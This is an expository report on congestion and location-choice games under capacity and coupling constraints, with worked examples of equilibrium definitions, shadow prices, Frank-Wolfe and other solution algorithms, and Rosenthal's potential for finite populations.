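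Larsson and Patriksson correct the occasional claim that the multipliers for road capacities are always unique. In *Traffic management through link tolls* (1997), they point out that when the multipliers are not unique, a planner can choose, among all the tolls that keep traffic within the limits, those that best serve a second goal.

### Individual rules and shared limits

If 70 of the 100 agents are barred from A, the equilibrium is (30, 70, 0), with payoffs of 11 at A and 7 at B. If everyone may use A but it holds only 30 agents, the same distribution maximises the potential, although the two rules affect the agents differently.

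In the first case, each agent's options are the same whatever the others do. The barred agents are all at the best location open to them, so this is an equilibrium under the report's opening definition. Flow conservation is also an individual rule, because it only describes the routes each driver could take alone. In the second case, an agent at B can't enter A because other agents fill it. The agent's options then depend on what the others choose, and the opening definition fails because agents at A get more than agents at B.

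Larsson and Patriksson trace the difference to the shape of the feasible set. When each rule applies to only one group, any permitted distribution of one group can occur with any permitted distribution of another, so each group can be checked separately, as Wardrop's equal-times rule requires. A shared limit connects the groups, because more agents from one group at A leave less room for the others.

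The natural way to adapt the definition of equilibrium is to require only that no agent can gain by a move the constraints allow. Every maximiser of the potential meets this condition, since profitable moves raise the potential. But some distributions meet it without maximising the potential.

Suppose there are two types of agents, each with mass 1. Location A can hold a mass of at most 1, and type 1 values it at 3 while type 2 values it at 6. Location B has unlimited room, and both types value it at 1. The price at each location equals its load.

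| Who is at A | Payoff of type 1 | Payoff of type 2 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

If type 1 is at A, no agent can gain by a permitted move. Type 1 would get less at B. Type 2 would get 5 at A, but A is full. Raising the potential to 6 would require the two types to change places, which no single agent can do. Every mixture of the two types that fills A is also stable in this sense.

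A fee for using A distinguishes between these cases. When type 2 is at A, any fee from 2 to 5 keeps type 2 there and type 1 away. When type 1 is at A, no fee works, because it would have to be at most 2 to keep type 1 there and at least 5 to keep type 2 away. In general, when the potential is concave and the rules are linear, a distribution maximises the potential exactly when some set of fees, charged only for limits that are fully used, makes it an ordinary equilibrium. Larsson and Patriksson prove this for road networks, with queueing delays in place of fees.

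The distribution to expect therefore depends on how places at A are allocated. If agents keep their places, type 1 can stay indefinitely. If the places are for sale, type 2 will buy them, since a place at A is worth 5 to type 2 and only 2 to type 1. If agents queue each time they use A, the wait will grow until type 1 gives up, but the higher potential may not make anyone better off. If waiting lowers an agent's payoff by 5, type 2 gains nothing from A, and the total payoff is 0, down from 2 when type 1 held the places.

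With one type and a separate cap on each location, there is no gap. Any location that pays more than the worst location in use must be full, and its extra payoff is the fee that the KKT conditions require. But a limit that covers several locations can create the gap even with one type. In the water example, (20, 80, 0) uses all 120 litres and gives payoffs of 14, 6 and 4. The agents at B would like to move to A, but each would need another litre. If one agent moved from B to A while a second moved from B to C, there would be enough water. The first would gain 8 but the second would lose 2, so no agent will move to C. The potential at (20, 80, 0) is 1,140, below the maximum of 1,162.5.

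### Road networks with capacities

Correa and colleagues studied this gap in their paper on networks with capacities. They define an equilibrium as a traffic pattern in which no driver could save time by switching to a route that still has room. In one of their examples, two groups of, say, 2,000 drivers each can cross a bridge with room for 2,000 cars or take another road. Both options are equally fast for the first group. For the second group, the bridge is faster until half of that group is on it, and then both options take the same time.

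In one equilibrium, 1,000 drivers of the second group use the bridge and nobody from the first group does. In another, the whole first group fills the bridge and the second group has to go round. Halfway between them, 1,000 drivers of the first group and 500 of the second are on the bridge, which has room for 500 more. More drivers of the second group would want to cross, so this is not an equilibrium, and the set of equilibria is not convex. The maximisers of the potential do form a convex set, in which 1,000 drivers of the second group always cross and the first group uses up to 1,000 of the remaining places.

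Equilibria under capacities can also be arbitrarily bad. Correa and colleagues use the Braess network, which has a narrow road and a wide road on each of two routes and an instant shortcut between the midpoints. They add a detour that takes M hours and let each narrow road carry at most half the drivers. If half the drivers use both narrow roads and the shortcut, both narrow roads are full, and everyone else has to take the detour. The average journey then lasts (M + 1)/2 hours. If half the drivers take each of the original routes instead, the average is 1½ hours. Both patterns are equilibria, and the ratio of their average journey times grows without limit as M increases.

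Correa and colleagues prove that the equilibrium that maximises the potential within the capacities obeys the same bounds on total travel time as equilibria on roads without capacities. For linear delays, its total travel time is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible. Another equilibrium sometimes has a lower total travel time.

A modeller can replace a hard limit on a road's traffic with a delay that rises towards infinity as the road fills up. Correa and colleagues show that as this extra delay shrinks towards zero at every load below capacity, the equilibrium traffic approaches a maximiser of the potential under the hard limit. The travel times may not approach those of the maximiser, though. Suppose 2,000 drivers choose between a road that takes one hour and has room for 1,000, and a road that takes two hours. Under the hard limit, 1,000 drivers use each road, for a total of 3,000 hours.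 With the steep delay, traffic on the first road builds up until that road also takes two hours, so the total is 4,000 hours, however small the extra delay is at lower loads. The extra hour on the first road is the shadow price of the limit, which drivers now experience as delay.

Hard limits can also help correct a traffic model. Larsson and Patriksson quote Hearn's 1980 complaint that the standard model can predict far more traffic on a road than engineers know the road can carry, and that the model's users then adjust the inputs until the output looks right. Larsson and Patriksson suggest adding the known limits as constraints instead. The multipliers then show how much to correct each road's travel-time function.

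### What counts as an available move

The repaired definition depends on which moves the limits allow, and *Computing User Equilibria for Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Hard Vehicle Capacities* (Harks, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) compares several versions. Larsson and Patriksson allow switches only to routes with room on every road. This rules out a switch between two routes that share a full road, even though the switching driver already has a place on it. Smith allows part of the traffic on a route to switch whenever the resulting traffic pattern stays within the limits. Harks and colleagues object that this lets large groups switch together, and Smith found that equilibria under his definition may not exist when delays depend on traffic elsewhere. Bernstein and Smith (1994) require only that no arbitrarily small group on one route can gain by switching together.

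The definition of equilibrium must consider moves by small groups, because an equilibrium may not exist if it considers moves by single agents instead. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) shows this for a continuum of agents who get an infinitely bad payoff at any overfull location. A single agent has no mass, so it can move to an exactly full location without exceeding the limit. The capped three-location example has no equilibrium when only single agents are considered. At (25, 75, 0), any single agent at B could gain 6 by moving to A, but if a positive mass of agents did so, A would be overfull.

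On trains, the order of boarding also matters, because passengers already on board keep their places. Suppose a train with 100 places stops at X, then Y, then Z. At X, 100 people want to go to Z and would save ten minutes by taking this train instead of the next one. At Y, another 100 people want to go to Z and would save an hour. The potential is highest when the people at Y get the places, but the people at X board first, so this is not an equilibrium. Harks and colleagues describe equilibria in this situation using a quasi-variational inequality, a condition in which the set of allowed alternatives changes with the current distribution. They prove that an equilibrium always exists. On data from the Hamburg suburban railway and Swiss long-distance trains, total travel time in the equilibria they computed was less than 8 per cent above the lowest possible.

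### Coupling constraints in games with finitely many players

The same problem arises in games with a finite number of players, where game theorists call shared limits coupling constraints. Debreu (1952) let each player's options depend on what the others do, and Rosen (1965) studied constraints that all players share. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a feasible combination of choices in which no player can gain by switching alone to another choice that keeps the combination feasible.

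Such games often have many equilibria. Zhu, Tembine and Başar (2018), in *Evolutionary Games for Multiple Access Control*, consider users who send data to one receiver that can handle only a limited total rate. Any division of the full capacity is an equilibrium if each user gets at least the rate possible when the receiver treats the other signals as noise, because no user can then send faster unless another slows down. These equilibria form a face of the polytope of feasible rates, so the equilibrium condition alone doesn't predict how users will share the capacity. Zhu and colleagues discuss ways to select one, including Rosen's normalised equilibrium. In its simplest form, this requires the shared limit to have the same shadow price for every player, the condition that picked out the better distribution in the example with two types.

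In *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) study constraints that need not be linear. They prove that a constrained equilibrium exists even when the set of feasible combinations of choices is not convex, as long as each player's own options form a convex set once the others have chosen, and a regularity condition holds. Finding a feasible combination can be NP-hard when the constraints are nonlinear, so their method for potential games needs a feasible starting point.

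In that method, every player repeatedly adjusts their choice in the direction that raises their own payoff plus a penalty term, which falls towards minus infinity as the players' choices approach a limit. The penalty is the same for all players, so the game with penalties is still a potential game. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that the players come within ε of a constrained equilibrium after a number of rounds at most proportional to 1/ε³. They tested the method on a network with five players and limits on two of its links. The equilibrium need not maximise the potential. But if the potential is concave and the limits are linear, the potential with penalties is also concave. Its slopes can then all be zero only at its maximum, and with a small penalty that maximum is close to the highest potential the limits allow.

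## Computing the equilibrium when the potential is concave

When the potential is concave and the constraints are linear, a computer can find a distribution whose potential is within any chosen tolerance of the maximum, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Each additional correct digit takes about the same amount of extra work.

Concavity is the main reason the equilibrium is easy to compute. At any distribution that does not maximise the potential, the payoffs point in a direction in which the potential rises, so a search cannot get stuck at a lower peak. Linear constraints keep each step fast. A computer can check whether a distribution satisfies them with a few multiplications per constraint, and finding the best places for everyone at fixed payoffs is a linear programme, the maximisation of a weighted sum under linear constraints.

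A concave potential can also be maximised efficiently under curved constraints, as long as the allowed distributions form a convex set and a computer can quickly test whether a distribution belongs to it. If the potential is not concave, linear constraints are not enough to guarantee this, since maximising even a quadratic function over a polytope is NP-hard in general.

### The problem behind each kind of price

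The potential subtracts the area under each price curve, so the shape of the prices determines which standard problem a computer has to solve.

| Price as the load grows | Area under the price curve | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in steps | Joined straight pieces | Linear programme |
| Rises in a straight line | Quadratic | Quadratic programme |
| Rises along any other curve | Convex | Convex programme |

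The three-location example is a quadratic programme, but it becomes linear if prices change only after every 20 agents. The price at A is then 3 for loads up to 20, 9 for loads from 20 to 40, and 15 for loads from 40 to 60, which are the values of 0.3a at the middle of each band. The price at B rises in the same way, from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and 9.

The linear programme has one variable for each band, the number of agents in it, which is at most 20 and is weighted by the band's payoff. The bands at A have payoffs of 17, 11 and 5, those at B have 13, 11, 9, 7 and 5, and those at C have at most 3. The optimal placement of 100 agents fills the five bands with the highest payoffs, which are 17, 13, 11, 11 and 9. This puts 40 agents at A and 60 at B, and the potential is 20 × 61 = 1,220, as before.

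The linear programme fills the first band at A before the second only because the first band gives a higher payoff, so the method relies on prices rising with use. If prices fell with use, the solution would fill the later, cheaper bands and leave the earlier ones empty, which no real crowd could do.

With 40 agents at A and 60 at B, each price is at a jump, from 9 to 15 at A and from 5 to 7 at B. A small fee or queue can set each price anywhere in its range, so this equilibrium is consistent with any common payoff between 7 and 9.

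### Searching for the common payoff

If there is one type and each price depends only on its own load, a single number determines the whole equilibrium. Suppose the common payoff is μ. Then each location must hold just enough agents to bring its payoff down to μ, or none if it is worth less than μ when empty. In the example,

a = (20 − μ)/0.3, b = (14 − μ)/0.1, c = (4 − μ)/0.1,

with zero in place of any negative result. The right μ is the one at which the loads add up to 100. Wardrop's method for parallel routes was the same search, with journey time in place of payoff.

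A higher μ places fewer agents, so each trial shows whether μ is too high or too low. The correct μ must lie between 0 and 20, because a payoff of 20 would place nobody and a payoff of 0 would place 246.7. Trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time gives the first four rows below.

| Trial payoff | A | B | C | Agents placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3 | 40 | 0 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 140 |
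| 7.5 | 41.7 | 65 | 0 | 106.7 |
| 8.75 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 0 | 90 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

After twenty halvings the range is less than 0.00002 wide. Since every price rises by at least 0.1 per agent, no load is then off by more than 0.0002. Halving never reaches 8 exactly, because 8 is two fifths of the way from 0 to 20 and halving only produces fractions whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/8.

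When prices are linear, there is an exact shortcut. As μ falls from 20, the locations come into use in order of their value, first A, then B at μ = 14, then C at μ = 4. The loads add up to 20 at μ = 14 and to 153.3 at μ = 4, so the total reaches 100 in between, where only A and B are in use, and one linear equation gives μ = 8. With fifty locations, this order leaves only fifty possible sets of locations in use, and sorting the values and checking these sets takes a fraction of a second.

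The search also handles a separate cap on each location. If A can hold only 25 agents, its load is the smaller of 25 and (20 − μ)/0.3, and a payoff of μ = 6.5 places 25 agents at A and the other 75 at B. The search is harder with several types of agent, because each type has its own common payoff. These payoffs have to be found together, since each type's choices change the prices that the others pay.

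### Halving in many dimensions

One trial halves the range of μ because it shows on which side the answer lies. Concavity gives a similar test for whole distributions. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so any distribution y with a higher potential than x must satisfy

(y₁ − x₁)F₁(x) + … + (yₙ − xₙ)Fₙ(x) > 0.

At the even split (50, 50, 0), for example, the payoffs are 5, 9 and 4, and the total payoff is 700. Any distribution (a, b, c) with a higher potential must therefore have 5a + 9b + 4c above 700, which rules out the part of the triangle of distributions on one side of a straight line.

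The ellipsoid method repeats this test. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain every allowed distribution, and tests its centre. If the centre breaks a constraint, that constraint rules out one half of the ellipsoid. If the centre satisfies every constraint, the payoffs there rule out one half. The method then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and tests the new centre.

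With n variables, each round multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2n+2)). For n = 50 this guarantees a reduction of only about 1 per cent, but the rate does not depend on the shape of the potential or the number of corners of the polytope. The number of rounds grows roughly as n² times the number of digits of accuracy required.

Khachiyan used this method in 1979 to prove that linear programmes can be solved in polynomial time. The lecture slides *Linear Programming III* estimate that it takes about mn³L arithmetic operations for m constraints, n variables and L bits of input. They describe the result as theoretical and advise against implementing the method.

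### The Frank-Wolfe method

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a more practical method in 1956. Each step finds the location that currently has the highest payoff. It then moves the population part of the way towards the distribution with everyone at that location, stopping where the potential along the way is highest.

Suppose all 100 agents start at C. The payoffs are 20 at A, 14 at B and −6 at C, so the target is (100, 0, 0). Moving everybody would be a mistake, since the payoff at A would drop to −10. If a share s of the agents moves, the potential is

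−100 + 2,600s − 2,000s²,

which is highest at s = 0.65. The new distribution is (65, 0, 35), where A and C both pay 0.5.

Location B, still empty, now has a payoff of 14, so the next target is (0, 100, 0). The best step goes 56.5 per cent of the way there, taking agents from A and C in proportion to their numbers, and gives about (28.3, 56.5, 15.2).

| Distribution | Payoffs at A, B, C | Potential | Gap |
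|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 100) | 20, 14, −6 | −100 | 2,600 |
| (65, 0, 35) | 0.5, 14, 0.5 | 745 | 1,350 |
| (28.3, 56.5, 15.2) | 11.5, 8.4, 2.5 | 1,126 | 316 |
| (40.3, 47.0, 12.7) | 7.9, 9.3, 2.7 | 1,153 | 139 |
| (33.2, 56.4, 10.4) | 10.1, 8.4, 3.0 | 1,165 | 170 |

The last column is the Frank-Wolfe gap, the total gain that agents could make by moving to the best location if payoffs stayed as they are. At (65, 0, 35) the agents receive 50 in total, and 100 agents at B would receive 1,400 at the current payoffs, so the gap is 1,350, or 13.5 per agent. The gap is zero exactly when the distribution passes Sandholm's frozen-payoff test, that is, at an equilibrium.

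The gap also limits how far a distribution's potential can be below the maximum, even when the maximum is unknown. By the tangent inequality, the maximum is at most the current potential plus the gap. At (65, 0, 35) this upper bound is 2,095, far above the true maximum of 1,220, but at (40.3, 47.0, 12.7) it is 1,292. The gap can increase from one step to the next, as it does in the last row, so a careful program keeps the lowest upper bound it has found so far.

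The gap also limits the error in the loads. If every price has a slope of at least s, the argument that earlier gave the bound e/s for payoff errors shows that a distribution with gap g is within √(g/s) of the equilibrium. In the example s is 0.1, so a distribution with a gap of 0.001 is within 0.1 of the equilibrium (40, 60, 0).

That argument does not use the potential, so the gap is also a valid certificate in games without one, as long as shifting agents reduces the advantage of the locations they join by at least some fixed rate. *A Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Strongly Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2025) adapts the method to such problems and tests it on road traffic. Its main attraction is that it avoids projection, the step in many alternative methods that finds the allowed distribution nearest to a given point.

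### Why the last agents are slow to move

Frank-Wolfe makes fast progress at first and then slows down. In the example, each step raises the potential by at least g²/8,000, where g is the gap, and the gap is never smaller than the remaining shortfall. When the shortfall is 10, a step may add as little as 0.0125. After k steps the shortfall is at most about 8,000/k, so ten times the accuracy may take ten times as many steps. This bound does not meet the polynomial-time standard, under which each new digit of accuracy should take the same amount of work as the last.

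The table shows the cause. No agent should stay at C, but each step moves only a fraction of them away, and more than ten remain after four steps. The targets also alternate between A and B, so the population zigzags around the right split.

Moving agents directly from the worst occupied location to the best one avoids this. *Bicriteria Traffic Assignment* (Aguirre, Kleywegt and Monteiro, 2026) describes a method of this kind that Dafermos proposed for roads in 1972. It moves drivers from the slowest route in use to the quickest.

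In the three-location example, the first such transfer leads from (0, 0, 100) to (65, 0, 35), as before. A and C then tie for the lowest payoff. Suppose the next transfer is from C. B's payoff is still higher than C's after all 35 agents move to B, so C empties and the distribution becomes (65, 35, 0). The payoffs are now 0.5 at A and 10.5 at B. Each agent who moves from A to B narrows this gap by 0.4, so 25 agents move, giving the exact equilibrium, (40, 60, 0). Reaching equilibrium usually takes many more than three transfers, but an unattractive location can empty in one.

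Interior-point methods, which Karmarkar introduced for linear programmes in 1984, approach the equilibrium from distributions in which every location has some agents. They add a bonus τ(ln a + ln b + ln c) to the potential, where τ is a small positive number. The bonus falls towards minus infinity as any load approaches zero, like the penalty in Jordan and Kamgarpour's method. At the maximum,

20 − 0.3a + τ/a = 14 − 0.1b + τ/b = 4 − 0.1c + τ/c = ν

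for some number ν. Multiplying each expression by its load and adding up shows that the total payoff is 100ν − 3τ. No payoff is above ν, so the gap is less than 3τ. When τ is small, C has about τ/4 agents, because the extra τ/c has to make up its shortfall of 4.

The method lowers τ a little at a time and corrects the loads after each reduction. The number of corrections needed to halve the gap grows only with the square root of the number of constraints, so this method meets the polynomial-time standard. But each correction requires solving a system of linear equations, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of variables.

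### Road networks

Frank-Wolfe works even when a road network has far more routes than any computer could list, because each step requires only the quickest route at current travel times. In the earlier network with twenty stages and more than a million routes, finding that route takes twenty comparisons, one per stage.

For other networks, Dijkstra's algorithm of 1959 finds the quickest routes from one origin to every destination in a single run. It works outwards from the origin, fixing the travel time to the nearest remaining junction at each step. The program then sends each trip's drivers along their quickest route, adds up the traffic on each road, and averages the result with the current traffic. It needs to store only one number per road. For taxi drivers who choose again after every ride, the corresponding calculation works backwards from the last time step, using the Q-values described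 earlier.

The gap on a network is the total travel time minus what the total would be if every driver took the quickest route and travel times stayed the same. In the Braess example, everyone travels for 1½ hours until the shortcut opens. A route through it then takes one hour at current traffic, so the gap is half an hour per driver. Traffic engineers usually divide the gap by the total travel time, which here gives a relative gap of one third. A relative gap of 10⁻⁵ means that drivers on half-hour journeys could save an average of 0.018 seconds each.

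*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, sorts the algorithms by what they store.

- Link-based methods such as Frank-Wolfe keep only the traffic on each road.
- Path-based methods keep the traffic on each route in use, which lets them make transfers like Dafermos's.
- Bush-based methods, which Dial and Bar-Gera developed independently in 1999, keep for each origin a part of the network without loops, called a bush, and move traffic between routes inside it.

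Bar-Gera's later method of paired alternative segments looks for two stretches of road that join the same two junctions and shifts traffic from the slower stretch to the quicker one. Many trips use the same pair, so one correction can help all of them.

Path-based methods must find the routes worth storing. Aguirre and colleagues first find the equilibrium on a short list of routes, then run a shortest-path calculation to check whether any route outside the list would be better. If so, they add it and repeat. When no route is better, the equilibrium on the short list is an equilibrium of the whole network.

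The problem is harder than the standard one when drivers care about tolls as well as time and each driver may weigh the two differently. If a driver's cost is t + ws, where t is the travel time, s the toll and w the driver's weight, the toll term acts like a value that differs between types. The potential for several types therefore still applies, but infinitely many weights would mean infinitely many types. Aguirre and colleagues show how to reduce this to a convex problem with finitely many variables, even if many drivers share some weights and no driver has others. The shortest-path calculation then has to find the route that minimises t + ws for every possible weight at once.

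Chicago Regional, a standard test network, has 39,018 roads and 1,790 zones where trips start and end. Describing its traffic by origin and road takes about 70 million variables, far fewer than the number of routes.

Many applied studies still use a faster form of Frank-Wolfe, called bi-conjugate Frank-Wolfe, which combines each new target with the two previous ones so that successive steps don't undo each other. *Urban Congestion Patterns under High Electric Vehicle Penetration* (2026) uses it for ten American cities, and *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) uses it for six. Both cite the amount of computation needed to find exact solutions for city-sized networks.

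Graphics processors can speed up the computation because they work on many destinations at once. *DiLLSUE* (2026) solves a related model, in which drivers choose among routes partly at random, to a relative gap below 10⁻⁷. On Sioux Falls, which has only 24 junctions, the graphics processor took two and a half times as long as an ordinary 32-core processor. On the larger Barcelona network, the graphics processor was three times as fast as the ordinary one. Networks that planners use are ten to a hundred times larger than these.

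### Flows in almost-linear time

Theorists have much faster algorithms for problems with a single flow. In *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022), Chen, Kyng and colleagues proved that a computer can find a minimum-cost flow on a network with m roads in a time that grows only slightly faster than m. Each road can have any convex cost function, in which case the algorithm finds the answer to as many digits as required. There is little room for improvement, because even reading the input takes a time proportional to m.

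Their algorithm repeatedly shifts traffic round a loop, adding it along one side and removing it from the other, much as Bar-Gera's method does with two stretches of road. It is faster because a data structure finds a good loop after each change without searching the whole network again. In 2023 van den Brand and colleagues found a version for linear costs that doesn't use random numbers.

The result covers drivers who share a destination, wherever they start, because drivers who meet at a junction are then interchangeable. It also covers location choice with any number of types, which can be written as a routing problem. Each type has a road to every location it may use, with a fixed cost equal to minus the location's value to that type. Each location has a road to a common exit, with a delay equal to the price. The minimum-cost flow through this network is the equilibrium assignment.

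Modelling a city where people travel to 1,790 different zones takes 1,790 flows that share the roads, so the almost-linear algorithm doesn't apply. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, note that interior-point methods currently give the fastest algorithms for both problems.

### Exact answers

All the methods so far can get as close to the equilibrium as we like, but in some games a computer can't calculate it exactly using only basic arithmetic. Suppose 3,000 drivers choose between a road that always takes two minutes and one that takes x² minutes when x thousand drivers use it. In equilibrium x is √2, so about 1,414 drivers use the second road. Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing whole numbers can't produce √2, because these operations only produce fractions and √2 is not a fraction.

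With linear prices and whole-number data, there is an equilibrium in which every load is a rational number. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a concave quadratic programme can be solved exactly in polynomial time. Problems with stepped prices also have exact solutions in rational numbers.

A stricter standard is based on how the number of arithmetic operations grows. The ellipsoid method needs more operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits, even if the number of constraints and variables stays the same. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls such methods weakly polynomial.

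In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many numbers the input contains. The numbers computed along the way must also not become too long, because squaring a number thirty times takes only thirty operations but gives a result with about a billion times as many digits.

The two ways of finding the common payoff in the three-location example illustrate this distinction. If the value of A were 20 million instead of 20, repeatedly halving the range would take about twenty more trials to reach the same accuracy, while sorting the values and solving one equation would take the same number of operations.

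### Prices that depend only on their own load

An objective is separable if it is a sum of functions of one variable each, as the potential is when every price depends only on its own load. *Convex Separable Optimization Is Not Much Harder than Linear Optimization* (Hochbaum and Shanthikumar, 1990) showed that maximising a concave objective of this kind reduces to solving a short series of linear programmes. The method replaces each curve with straight pieces, as in the example with bands of 20 agents, solves the linear programme, and repeats with finer pieces near the solution.

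In the three-location example, bands of 50 agents would give (50, 50, 0) and bands of 10 would give (40, 60, 0). These solutions differ by less than one wide band at every location. Hochbaum and Shanthikumar prove that the coarse solution is always within a limited number of wide bands of the fine one, so each new linear programme needs to cover only a small range around the last solution. The limit depends on the constraints and is smallest for those of a single flow, which are totally unimodular.

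The number of linear programmes still grows with the number of digits required. This is unavoidable for general curved prices, because Hochbaum proved in 1994 that no algorithm using only arithmetic and comparisons can be strongly polynomial for them, even if the only constraint is the total mass.

Linear prices are the exception. In 2012 Végh answered a question of Hochbaum's by finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for minimum-cost flows in which each road's cost is quadratic. The algorithm computes exact equilibria for drivers who share a destination when delays are linear, and for any number of types choosing among locations with linear prices. Végh's bound on the number of operations is proportional to m⁴ log m, where m is the number of roads. Chicago Regional has 39,018 roads, so m⁴ is more than 10¹⁸, and the bound doesn't guarantee a practical running time on networks of that size.

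### Linear programming in November 2026

Stepped prices lead to linear programmes. Smale listed finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for these among the great mathematical problems of the twenty-first century, and Dadush and colleagues still described the general question as open in October 2026. OpenAI released a solution on 24 November, alongside several other proofs about optimisation and combinatorics that Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that an AI model wrote the paper containing the solution and that its key claims have been formalised in the proof checker Lean.

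Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, have already adapted one part of the algorithm to a class of two-player games. Their version resembles the search for a common payoff, but it looks for a list of prices. Each trial tests one list and gives an instruction to raise or lower each price. Only the instruction for the price furthest from its required value has to be right. After a polynomial number of trials, the search produces a list that meets every requirement consistent with the instructions.

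The new algorithm changes little for many games with stepped prices, because strongly polynomial algorithms for them already existed. Tardos found one for minimum-cost flows in 1985, and one in 1986 for linear programmes whose constraint coefficients are small whole numbers. The second applies to many flows that share the same roads, so it covers a city with stepped delays and any number of destinations.

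The new result also covers constraints with arbitrary coefficients. One example is a long list of shared limits like the one on water, where the amount of each resource an agent uses depends on its location. Another is the flow equations for taxi drivers, where the coefficients are the probabilities that a ride ends in each place. If payoffs change in steps, both problems can now be solved exactly in strongly polynomial time. A single step of Frank-Wolfe under such constraints can also be computed exactly in strongly polynomial time, whatever the shape of the prices, because finding the best target at fixed payoffs is a linear programme.

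Linear prices make the potential quadratic, so the new algorithm doesn't apply to them directly. Végh's algorithm handles linear prices for a single flow, but not for many flows that share roads or for agents with arbitrary shared limits.

The same batch of papers also shows that a polytope's flat sides and corners don't by themselves make it easy to search. The simplex method, the oldest method for linear programmes, moves from corner to corner along the edges. OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of this kind always exists between any two corners. Huiberts concludes that no simplex method that visits only exact corners can run in polynomial time on every linear programme. However, the smallest counterexample she mentions has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and she and her colleagues had already shown that simplex methods run in polynomial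 time if they slightly perturb the limits in the constraints.

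## Whole agents: finite populations and integer solutions

The equilibria in the previous sections can include fractions of agents. With the limit on water, for example, 27.5 agents used A. If the 100 units are 100 people, the loads have to be whole numbers, and each person who moves changes the price a little. Someone considering a move must then compare their current payoff with the payoff at the new location after their own arrival.

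Write nᵢ for the number of agents at location i. The distribution is an equilibrium if

vᵢ − pᵢ(nᵢ) ≥ vⱼ − pⱼ(nⱼ + 1) for every occupied location i and every other location j.

Game theorists call this a pure equilibrium because nobody randomises. In a mixed equilibrium, agents may choose at random, each with their own fixed probabilities.

### Rosenthal's potential

Rosenthal's potential has a sum where the continuum version has an integral:

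P(n) = Σᵢ [ vᵢnᵢ − (pᵢ(1) + pᵢ(2) + … + pᵢ(nᵢ)) ].

If an agent moves from i to j, the price sum at i loses its last term, pᵢ(nᵢ), and the price sum at j gains the term pⱼ(nⱼ + 1). The potential therefore changes by

[vⱼ − pⱼ(nⱼ + 1)] − [vᵢ − pᵢ(nᵢ)],

which is exactly the agent's gain. Every improving move raises P, so agents who make improving moves one at a time can never return to an earlier distribution. Since there are finitely many distributions, the moves must end, and they end only where nobody can gain. A pure equilibrium therefore exists, even if prices fall with use.

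In the three-location example, P equals the continuum potential minus (0.15a + 0.05b + 0.05c), because each agent's own arrival now lowers the payoff they receive.

| Distribution | Potential | Improving move | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (39, 61, 0) | 1,210.9 | B to A | 0.1 |
| (40, 60, 0) | 1,211 | None | – |
| (41, 59, 0) | 1,210.7 | A to B | 0.3 |

The only equilibrium distribution of the 100 agents is 40 at A, 60 at B and none at C. An agent at C receives at most 3.9 and would receive at least 4 at B, so C must be empty. With C empty, agents at A want to leave if A has 41 or more agents, and agents at B want to move to A if A has 39 or fewer. The numbers at each location are therefore unique, but there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose which 40 agents go to A.

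Ties can produce several equilibria even when prices strictly increase. Suppose three agents choose between two identical locations, each worth 10 with a price equal to its load. With two agents at one location and one at the other, the payoffs are 8 and 9. An agent who moved from the fuller location to the other would still get 8. So (2, 1) and (1, 2) are both equilibria, and both have a potential of 26. With a continuum, the even split would be the only equilibrium. The uniqueness proof for a continuum doesn't carry over because it compares two equilibria with the distribution halfway between them, which here would put one and a half agents at each location.

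The equilibria can't differ by much, however. Suppose one type of agent chooses among locations with strictly increasing prices, and that x and y are both equilibria. Location i has more agents at y, and location j has more at x. Nobody at j wants to move to i at x, and nobody at i wants to move to j at y, so

vᵢ − pᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ vᵢ − pᵢ(xᵢ + 1) ≤ vⱼ − pⱼ(xⱼ) ≤ vⱼ − pⱼ(yⱼ + 1) ≤ vᵢ − pᵢ(yᵢ).

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Therefore yᵢ = xᵢ + 1 and xⱼ = yⱼ + 1. The two equilibria differ by at most one agent at any location, and only when the payoffs tie exactly. If the first of the two identical locations were worth 10.1 instead of 10, (2, 1) would be the only equilibrium.

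### Routes

Rosenthal's argument also works for agents who choose bundles of resources, such as the roads on a route. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, illustrate it with three drivers who travel from S to T through X, Y or both. The table gives the time each driver needs on a road.

| Road | 1 driver | 2 drivers | 3 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
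| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose Ann drives S–X–Y–T, Bob S–X–T and Carol S–Y–T. Their times are 9, 5 and 9. Carol can save 1 by switching to Bob's route. Ann's time is then 7, and she can cut it to 5 by taking Carol's old route. After that, nobody can gain by switching. Rosenthal's sum of delays, which is minus the potential, falls from 18 to 17 and then to 15. Each fall equals the time saved by the driver who switches.

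To see why this always happens, suppose we put the drivers in some order and assign each one the travel time they would have if only they and the drivers before them were on the roads. The sum of these times doesn't depend on the order, so we can put the driver who switches routes at the end. That driver's assigned time is then their actual travel time both before and after the switch, and nobody else's assigned time changes.

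### From whole agents to a continuum

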